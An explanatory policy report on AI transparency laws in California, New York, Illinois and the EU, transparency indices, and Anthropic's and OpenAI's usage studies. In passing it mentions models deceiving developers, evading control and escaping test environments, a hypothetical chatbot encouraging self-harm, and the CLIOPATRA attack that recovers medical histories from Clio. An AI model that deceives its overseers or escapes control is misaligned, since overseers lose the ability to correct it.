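# Transparency obligations for AI developers beyond catastrophic risk: reporting on usage, ordinary harms and deployment impacts

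## What AI developers must already report, and what those reports leave out

Transparency obligations legally require AI developers to give the public or a government information about AI systems. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such obligations for the companies that build the most capable models, and the European Union has similar rules. Most of what these companies must report concerns extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a system that escapes human control. The laws require much less reporting on the deployment footprint, meaning everything a system does in the world once people use it.

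A developer is a company that builds an AI model or system and makes it available, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's system in its own work, such as an employer that screens job applicants with a tool it has bought. The developer can count conversations across all its customers but seldom learns what happened to a rejected applicant. The employer knows whom it rejected, though it does not know how the tool behaves elsewhere.

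Most large developers publish a system card with each new model. It describes the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards in place on release day. Transparency reports, of the kind internet companies have long published, come out on a regular schedule and give the same categories of information each time, so readers can compare one period with the next. A system card can't support that comparison, because the developer writes it before the public has used the model.

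Reports also differ in who can read them. The public sees what a developer posts on its website. A regulator can receive more in confidence, including information too sensitive to publish, such as a trade secret (information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect). The regulator may also have the power to investigate or fine. A vetted researcher is an outsider whom a regulator has approved to receive non-public company data for a stated study.

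### California's SB 53

Oversight of the most advanced AI models relied largely on voluntary commitments before California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the act now covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

A developer's duties under the act depend on two thresholds, one for computing and one for revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Neither threshold depends on the number of users, so the developer of a chatbot with ten million users can fall outside the act if the underlying model was trained with less computing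 than the threshold.

The duties below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act's full text in an archive of AI legislation. Only large developers must produce the safety framework and the quarterly summary.

| What the developer produces | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk | Standing document, with a review at least once a year | The public |
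| Release report: languages, intended uses and restrictions; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | With each new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in use inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
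| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |

The drafters named the release report a "transparency report", which is confusing because developers publish it once per model, not on a regular schedule. It is much closer to a system card, and a developer may meet the duty by putting the information in one. The act has no provision for vetted researchers.

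Nearly everything in the table depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to either "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or property losses above one billion dollars. Serious injuries count toward the first threshold, as the California State Assembly's official committee analysis confirms, though summaries, including Brookings's, sometimes shorten it to fifty deaths.

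Size alone is not enough. The harm must come from "a single incident", and in that incident the model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

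The term "critical safety incident" is slightly broader. It covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. It also covers "loss of control" of a model, and the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), if either leads to death or injury, with no minimum number of victims.

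Developers can redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of these reports each year, which should reveal trends but not the companies involved.

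Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the companies that Brookings lists. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

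New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a different kind of law from California's, but the final version is close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, and the frameworks and release reports they require are nearly identical. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, calls them identical, but the bill text from the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while a California developer need only describe how it "approaches" it. Whether that difference produces fuller documents will depend on the regulator.

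New York's procedures are stricter. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts before they may operate in the state, and they must fund the office that supervises them. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. As in California, incident reports are exempt from public records requests. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) dates the opening of the registration portal to 10 November 2026 and the announcement of the enforcement unit to a week later.

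Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act that requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Because the audit checks compliance with a law about catastrophic risk, the documents it covers will be about catastrophic risk too.

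In the European Union, the duties come from the AI Act. Developers of general-purpose AI can meet them by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. Its signatories write a safety framework, much as developers do in California, but they send their full report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The risks they must assess include harmful manipulation of people, which has no counterpart in SB 53. The AI Act, as adopted, gave the Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose AI from August 2026.

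### A chatbot that harms people one at a time

Suppose a large frontier developer's chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and each week its encouragement contributes to serious self-harm by one user in a million, each already in distress. That is 100 people a week, or about 5,200 a year, over a hundred times the number in SB 53's definition.

None of this would amount to a catastrophic risk, because more than fifty people must be harmed in one incident, and here there are thousands of incidents with one victim each. A lawyer could argue that a single faulty update caused them all and should count as the incident. But the model must also have done one of three listed things, and encouraging self-harm is not among them unless a court reads one of the listed crimes very widely.

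The act sets a lower threshold for "loss of control", where a single injury is enough, but it doesn't define the phrase. A model that runs on its developer's servers and gives terrible answers to the people who write to it is not out of control in any ordinary sense.

The developer would have had to publish a release report listing the chatbot's intended uses, any restrictions on its use and a way to get in touch. No later report would have to describe how people actually used it. A bereaved parent could write to the developer, or to the Office of Emergency Services, which must accept incident reports from the public. The parent would have to explain why the death qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the office could choose not to review the report. The developer would have no duty to count the injuries or publish their rate.

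The act's supporting provisions have the same limit. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with their own frameworks, but a false claim that a chatbot is safe for distressed teenagers would fall under consumer law. The new whistleblower protections are for employees who work on critical safety incidents, so someone on a team that handles self-harm would probably have to rely on California's older, general protections.

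The same is true under New York's act, whose 72-hour deadline is irrelevant if nothing triggers it. The European rules cover more, because a single death, or serious harm to one person's health, can count as a serious incident that the developer must report to the AI Office. Even then, the office would receive separate accounts of individual cases, without the number of conversations that caused no harm.

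These acts do not override other laws. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* reproduces New York's clause saying so, SB 53 has a similar one, and California has separate legislation on companion chatbots. The hypothetical developer might well have obligations under other laws, but the acts written to make advanced AI transparent would not impose them.

### No general federal duty

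Federal law does not fill the gap. The Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported on 16 September, in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, that no broad US requirement obliges developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Congress was considering bills, including one on reporting attempts by AI systems to evade human oversight, but there is no sign that any had passed by mid-November. On 18 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was still criticising Washington's "reckless failure to create any form of meaningful AI oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom is partisan, but he would have been unlikely to say this if Congress had just created a reporting duty.

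The existing federal rules are older ones that only sometimes apply to AI companies. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Some healthcare and financial firms must tell people when their personal data leaks, and every state has its own breach law. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its product. Merken and Scarcella explain that a developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone unless one of these rules applies. None of the rules would produce a regular count of ordinary harms, meaning harms to individuals or groups that fall below the catastrophic threshold.

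### What stays outside

SB 53 grew out of advice that was broader than the act. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended "adverse event reporting" so that governments could learn about harms that arise in practice. They thought existing agencies could often act on such reports without new powers. They named downstream impacts among the areas where information was lacking, and suggested that a threshold for regulation might count users as well as computing power. Their study does not cover labour, the environmental effects of data centres or the full range of misuse. The legislature kept incident reporting and stated in the act's preamble that it allows monitoring of AI's effects after deployment, but defined incidents so narrowly that most of those effects are excluded. The narrow definition has serious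 defenders, who worry that a broader one would add costs and weaken the act's focus.

Five parts of the footprint are left with little or no coverage in these laws:

- Usage: how many people use a system, where, for what tasks and with what results. A school authority that is writing rules on chatbots needs to know how many children use them, and whether for essays or for company.
- Ordinary harms, such as self-harm, abuse imagery, fraud, bias and bad advice. A consumer regulator needs the number of cases and also the denominator, the total of users or conversations behind them, to tell a rare failure from a common one.
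- Labour. A government that pays for retraining would like to know which tasks employers are handing to AI before the redundancies arrive.
- Energy and water. A utility has to decide years ahead how much capacity to build, and a water district has to know what a data centre will draw in a dry summer.
- Effects on information. Election officials can correct false answers about voting only if they know what people ask and what the systems tell them.

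*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes the act's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. That is a good reason to have such a law, but it makes the omissions matter more. If developers report only on catastrophic risks, legislators writing the next law will know a fair amount about those risks but will have only what companies chose to publish about jobs or self-harm.

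California has begun to cover some items on the list by other means. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarises laws Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, which require employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff and strengthen the rules that help people identify AI-generated material. The layoff duty falls on the employer, who is usually a deployer, and the system's developer still reports nothing about jobs.

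California's newest plans mostly extend its work on catastrophic risk. In November 2026 a state report recommended government-set baseline standards, independent testing throughout a model's life, an emergency shutdown power and wider incident reporting. None of these recommendations is law yet. Wider reporting could in principle cover harms to individual users, but the incidents the governor cites in support involve models that escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in other companies' systems.

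## What thirteen developers publish by choice

Where no law requires developers to report on their systems in everyday use, the public depends on what they choose to publish. Two reviews have tried to measure how much developers disclose. A team led from Stanford University scores companies on a fixed list of questions, and a non-profit organisation rates how the industry's reporting practices are changing. Each covers thirteen developers, and nine appear in both.

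### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Stanford team published its first Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. A foundation model is a large AI model that companies can build into many different products, like the models behind ChatGPT. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores each company on a hundred questions, called indicators, about its flagship model. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Thirty-four indicators cover how the model is made, including its training data and energy use, and thirty cover the model itself and its release. The other thirty-six are "downstream" indicators, which cover who uses the model, for what, and how the company deals with problems.

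In spring 2025 the team asked 23 companies to fill in a report, and seven agreed. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team used public sources to write reports for six companies that had not agreed but were too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. An AI agent helped with the search and found relevant material that the human researchers had missed. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so people had to check its finds.

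Two team members scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Every company then received its draft scores and could object or add information. These exchanges raised the average score by almost ten points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained nineteen. Because companies had this chance to correct their scores, a missing point probably means that a participating company did not want to publish the information or did not have it.

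The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66. The developers of the best-known chatbots were mostly in the middle, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31.

Companies did best on the downstream indicators, earning about half the points on average. Many of those points are for documents that a company would probably publish anyway, such as its acceptable use policy. The average drops to 25% for the indicators on usage data and 29% for those on impact, which cover the products built on the model, its users and its government contracts.

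The group scores determine some individual answers. If a company scored zero or full marks in a group, we know its answer on every point in that group. Meta earned two of the five points on acceptable use, and every company earned the two for stating who may use the model and for what, so Meta earned none for enforcement.

| Indicator | Average for its group | Earned the point | Did not earn it |
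|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of usage | 25% | Writer | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI |
| Usage by geography | 25% | Writer | The same six |
| Five largest government contracts | 29% | No certain case | Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, xAI |
| Misuse incidents | 43% | IBM | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI |
| Frequency of policy enforcement | 69% | Anthropic | Meta |

Companies missing from a row had group scores in between, which fit either answer.

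Writer got full marks on usage even though Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. A scoring rule probably explains this. A company that lacks information can still earn the point by admitting this and naming whoever has it. Writer and IBM sell to other businesses, and both disclosed that they lacked information from deployers about how heavily customers used their models and for what. Anthropic earned only three of the five usage points, but a regulator would learn more about what people do with AI from its published analysis of a million conversations.

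### The seventeen-point fall

The average had been 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's announcement, mentions only briefly that the criteria had changed, and by the following April Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had included the decline. Some companies did become less transparent, but the headline figure exaggerates the change.

The nine companies in both editions of the index averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points, compared with seventeen for the overall average. The rest of the overall drop comes from the changed list of companies. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and the five companies that left after 2024 had averaged a little over 60.

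Even the six points are not a like-for-like comparison, because only nine of the hundred indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team had rewritten, split or merged the rest. It deliberately made some indicators harder to meet. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

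Scores also depend on who writes the report. All nine companies filed their own in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to write them for Anthropic and Mistral. A company that files its own report can disclose facts that outsiders couldn't find, and the seven that did so in 2025 averaged 54 points, against 25 for the other six. Part of that gap probably reflects a difference in attitude, because the companies that filed their own reports also did better on six indicators where the evidence has to be public whoever writes the report, with 4.6 points against 3.5. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, but it had also replaced an open model, whose weights anyone could download, with a closed one.

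The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page. Some companies could still answer the harder questions, since IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72.

The firmest evidence of decline comes from cases in which a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed a year earlier. Wan and colleagues give several:

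- AI21 Labs reported the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. It also stopped publishing its figures for computing, energy and carbon emissions.
- OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power.
- Meta still gave the type of chip it trained on but not the number. It released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and no longer listed the kinds of harmful content that the model should avoid.
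- OpenAI had explained, in its documentation for GPT-4, how staff and automated systems detected misuse and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. The system card for its later o3 model had far less on enforcement.

These examples are too few to measure the industry's decline in transparency, but they show how easily a company can withdraw voluntary information. A consumer regulator would want to follow OpenAI's enforcement process from year to year. Wan and colleagues connect the withdrawals to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market.

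There appears to be no 2026 edition. In early December 2026 Stanford CRFM still presented the December 2025 results as the latest, although companies have since replaced most of the models it scored. The team had expected the next edition to show that developers were more open about their training data, because the EU's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of that data.

### Why sellers to business score higher

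The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. They and Amazon, which the team puts in the same category, averaged 68. The seven companies that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5.

Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions than consumers do. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know whether the training data was pirated and how the developer tested for bias. Few consumers choose a chatbot on that basis. IBM treats openness as a selling point, and IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises IBM's score of 95 and its 23-point lead over the next company. Business customers can't be the whole explanation, though, because Amazon also sells to businesses and scored only 39.

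IBM may also have less reason to keep its training compute secret than companies competing to build the largest models. It reported training one of its Granite models with 5.66 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. If Granite is typical of IBM's models, SB 53 places no duties on IBM, the most open company in the index.

Business-focused companies outscored the rest by the widest margin on the indicators about building a model, where they earned around five times as many points. This extra disclosure is much less useful for finding out what happens to the people who use the model.

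### What a point is worth

IBM's score of 95 is a poor guide to how much a reader can learn from its answers. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, which reproduces those answers, shows that the company earned several points for things it does not do. It earned one for explaining how it tells users that it trains on their data, because it answered that it does not train on their data. It earned another for what it pays to license data, although it said that its contract with one supplier forbids disclosure. These rules are reasonable. Without the first, a company would lose a point for avoiding a practice that many users dislike.

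IBM also states there that it "does not monitor or log foundation model input". This protects its customers' privacy, but it leaves IBM with no log from which to count the conversations in which its model gave dangerous advice. A company that keeps no such logs can have nothing to report about ordinary harms, even if it is entirely open about them.

The scorers judged whether an answer met the criterion for disclosure, not whether it was true. Presentation probably helped IBM's score too, since almost all of its answers followed the format of the sample answers the team gave companies. The paper discloses that the Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, and states that these did not affect the results. Google scored 41, so there is little sign that it was favoured.

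For ordinary harms, the choice of indicators is the more serious limitation. One indicator covers an assessment of the model's benefits, and others cover misuse incidents and enforcement statistics, but none covers how often harm occurs among all users or conversations. OpenAI had published figures on users' mental health, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that no indicator corresponded to them. A developer could therefore publish the kind of rate a regulator most needs without changing its score.

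The companies give different reasons for withholding information, and the differences matter for the design of a law. For 27 indicators, Anthropic's entry is a standard sentence about protecting competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons, citing trade secrets for computing power and model design, and the difficulty of measurement for some effects of its models after release. A government could help with measurement by setting a common method, but it would have a harder time with a company that regards the figure as a secret.

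### Partnership on AI's ratings

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), published in April, covers only what developers disclose about their models after release. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, universities and civil-society groups. Its researchers, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, they assessed four broad practices, divided into 19 processes.

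The table's examples come from the previous year's report, Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, which set out the method. The ratings cover progress between 2025 and 2026.

| Practice | Examples of what it involves | Leading companies | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Publishing total usage by country, sector or purpose | Significant | Limited or moderate |
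| Enable and share research on effects on society | Reporting on jobs, the environment and AI-generated media; giving outside researchers data and funding | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Monitoring for them, publishing summaries, reporting to a third party | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Publishing summaries and explaining what follows a complaint | Moderate | Moderate |

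The uncertain entry in the first row comes from Partnership on AI's web summary, which rates the rest of the field "limited" in one version of the table and "moderate" in another. Usage is the practice on which the leaders improved most, so the choice of rating affects how far behind the other developers appear to be.

"Significant" here refers to one year's improvement from a low base. In 2025, Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that companies running their own closed models shared usage data, with Anthropic the early exception. They also found that developers monitored for abuse but seldom published summaries of the results. A few companies can therefore earn the leading developers a good rating while most of the industry changes little.

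The two reviews differ in ways that may explain why one found decline and the other progress. Much of the index concerns how companies build their models, which Partnership on AI mostly leaves out. Partnership on AI's review also came later, so it had several more months of published usage studies to draw on. Its thirteen companies do not include xAI or Midjourney, the two lowest scorers in the index.

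Partnership on AI found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. Developers that host their own services can study usage without compromising privacy, which weakens one common excuse for not publishing usage data. Developers of open models have a harder task because they can't see how a model is used once other people run it on their own computers. Companies have warned about AI's effect on entry-level jobs but have not published research on the possible mistreatment of the workers who prepare their training data.

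Information about harm has not kept up, and Partnership on AI concluded that the prevalence of harms and serious incidents is still unknown. Developers do report child sexual abuse material that people generate with their systems or upload to them, probably because US law already requires online services to report such material when they find it. Nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. Companies also voluntarily share information about some security incidents. They ask users for feedback on security flaws more readily than on wider safety problems, so the harms they hear about are likely to be the ones that engineers know how to fix.

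The ratings call for some caution. A reader can look up an index score indicator by indicator, but "moderate" is a summary judgement on which two careful people might differ. Like the index, the ratings measure whether companies disclose information, so a usage study can earn credit even if its categories hide the cases a regulator cares about.

Partnership on AI also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead developers to share information confidentially. Journalists and outside researchers can't check these reports. Confidential reporting can still be useful, and Pratt and Tanjaya themselves had recommended giving information to trusted third parties as well as to the public. In California, confidential reports also leave out most ordinary harms because of SB 53's narrow definitions.

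## Usage data in Anthropic's and OpenAI's studies of their own users

Partnership on AI judged that the leading developers had improved most at reporting usage, and Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures several times a year on what people do with their chatbots. The conversations are sensitive, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and business plans, and there are far too many for staff to read even if users would accept it. Both companies therefore have AI models read the conversations, and they publish only totals and general descriptions.

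### How Clio works

Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is Anthropic's system for analysing conversations with its chatbot, Claude. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks for help with a letter to her landlord about mould, and mentions her street and her daughter's asthma.

1. A model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out private details, so the answer might be "write a complaint about housing conditions". Ordinary software counts simpler features, such as the number of messages.
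2. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups neighbouring answers into clusters. The letter probably joins other housing disputes.
3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to leave out private details.
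5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Clio then groups the clusters, which can number in the thousands, under broader headings. An analyst can browse the clusters but sees no conversations. Anthropic's definition of private information includes even details that would identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

Anthropic also uses Clio to catch misuse, with some of its privacy protections switched off. For this work, it keeps the small clusters, skips the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. In one case, Anthropic used Clio to find many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. The company can therefore find out much more about misuse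 than its usage reports contain.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, and the test covered only topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original study did not validate questions about Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state. A regulator worried about self-harm would want to ask those questions.

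Anthropic tested Clio's privacy protections on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. In 2026 it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from a newer set of clusters. They identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

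*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a different result from a more hostile test, in which an attacker plants conversations in the data before Clio analyses it. The test ran a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real public ones. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats. The success rate fell as the total number of chats grew.

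Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described filters it was working on, but it doubts that anyone could carry out the attack in practice, because an outsider would not know the sampling dates or the research question in advance, and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic. In its appendix, the company calls this "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". Annamalai and colleagues reply that once Anthropic gives more outside researchers access, those researchers, or people they know, could have this knowledge.

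Nobody has shown that this has happened to a real user. The dispute still matters for any reporting duty, because an attacker could use a fixed public schedule to decide when to plant the chats, and more detailed reports would make the attack more rewarding. Annamalai and colleagues chose Clio because Anthropic had documented it well enough for them to copy, so secrecy about a rival system is not evidence that it is safer.

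### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index applies this kind of analysis to the economy, partly by matching conversations to the tasks of particular occupations. The newest edition dates from June 2026, and in mid-November Anthropic's dashboard for the index still listed 26 June as its last update.

Earlier editions each relied on about a week of data. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026), for example, used conversations from 5 to 12 February. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, and the results show how misleading a single week could be. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The personal share of conversations rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

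The June edition also classifies what people got from their conversations. In ordinary chats and in Cowork, an agent for office tasks, 93% of conversations produced some kind of output. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), while code and other technical work made up about a sixth. People delegated more in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 exchanges in chat or Cowork and a single prompt in Claude Code.

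### OpenAI's study and its successor

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger service, which had 700 million weekly users by July 2025. The team, from OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. An AI tool removed identifying details, and a model then sorted each message into predefined categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Nobody on the team read the messages. To check the model's accuracy, the team compared its labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share.

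Work-related messages fell from 47% of all messages in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025, but their number more than tripled, to 716 million a day, because total use grew so fast. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up about 77% of use. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, or about 50 million a day at June 2025 volumes.

In February 2026, OpenAI turned the study into a regular series called Signals and promised quarterly updates in the launch report (OpenAI, 2026). *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), updated on 26 October, includes data up to September. Anyone may reuse the figures if they credit the source (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *Download data and methodology*, 2026).

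Signals has a stronger privacy guarantee than Clio. It consists of numbers in fixed categories, so OpenAI can apply differential privacy, which adds small random changes calibrated so that nobody can work back from the published figures to the underlying data. Tamkin and colleagues thought this kind of guarantee would be hard to apply to Clio's written descriptions. However, fixed categories cannot reveal uses that nobody thought to list, and finding such uses was one of Clio's main purposes.

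The Signals sample is also small for some purposes. In its data dictionary, OpenAI gives the sample size as 100,000 messages a month and warns that figures for small groups are less precise. A US state that sends 0.1% of the world's messages would contribute about 100 messages to a month's sample, and a topic that makes up 2% of the state's use would appear in about two of them.

| | Economic Index, June 2026 | *How People Use ChatGPT* | Signals, October 2026 |
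|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Some conversations every day | One message from each of about 1.1 million conversations | 100,000 messages a month |
| Period | Spring 2026 | May 2024 to June 2025 | July 2024 to September 2026 |
| Programming interface, which lets other companies build on the model | Included, with separate results | Excluded | Excluded |
| Purpose | Work, personal or coursework | Work or not | Work or not |
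| Other categories | Over 30 types of output, plus occupational tasks | 24 topics; asking, doing or expressing | Broad topics; asking, doing or expressing |

Both of OpenAI's studies exclude business accounts. If an employer buys such accounts for its staff, their work messages drop out of the sample, and the measured share of work messages falls even though the staff still use ChatGPT at work. OpenAI acknowledges that Signals probably under-represents business and technical use. Anthropic's original Clio study also excluded business customers.

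Chatterji and colleagues also excluded users who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of training on their messages, deleted conversations, banned accounts and logged-out users. These exclusions are defensible on privacy grounds, but they remove some of the people and chats that matter most to a regulator. A school authority can learn nothing about children from the study. Banned accounts presumably contain some of the worst misuse, and people may well delete conversations that embarrass or distress them. The main text of Anthropic's June edition doesn't mention minors or deleted chats.

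The choice of denominator can exaggerate differences between the two companies' users. Chatterji and colleagues contrast the 4.2% of ChatGPT messages that concern programming with an earlier Anthropic figure of 33% for Claude. But the Claude figure is a share of work-related conversations only, while the ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages. Technical help of all kinds made up just over 10% of ChatGPT's work-related messages in July 2025. Compared with that figure, Claude's share is about three times as large, not eight times.

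### One set of chats, two work shares

OpenAI's classifier labels messages by whether they seem "likely to be related to doing some work/employment". Anthropic uses three categories, which it introduced in January's edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026), for work, personal use and coursework. The table applies a strict version of each scheme to the same 100 imaginary chats.

| Type of chat | Number | Two categories | Three categories |
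|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks for a current job | 30 | Work | Work |
| Job applications | 10 | Not work | Work |
| Coursework | 20 | Not work | Coursework |
| Everything else | 40 | Not work | Personal |
| Work share | | 30% | 40% |

The ten-point gap comes from the job applications. Anthropic groups them with work-related tasks, while OpenAI's question, read strictly, excludes them, though OpenAI's model might not always apply it that strictly.

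Readers can also overstate work use by assuming that every chat that isn't personal is for work. Someone who knew only that 40% of these chats were personal would then put the work share at 60%. This mistake is easy to make with the June edition, which gives prominence to the personal share. The other 65% of weekday conversations includes students' essays, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 27% work share.

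### What the data can and cannot answer

OpenAI's launch report suggests that governments use Signals to decide where to invest and what training to fund, but it gives no example of a government that had done so. Economists have already drawn findings from usage data. Chatterji and colleagues linked ChatGPT use to the occupations and education of about 130,000 users, through a system that only returned results for groups of at least 100 people. They found that educated users in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is using Claude Code sessions to estimate how much time programmers save, and its early results suggest that newer models save more.

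Usage data is weaker evidence of results, because it covers only the conversation. For example, Clio can count letters to landlords about mould, but not how many led to repairs. The most frequent uses also may not be the most valuable. *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, while the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

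Anthropic has tried to fill this gap for jobs with a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, included in the June edition. Of these, 10% thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year. Anthropic does not present the respondents as typical workers. Around 30% were in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of the US workforce, and only 12% were women. People who have already lost work to AI may also have less reason to use Claude for work.

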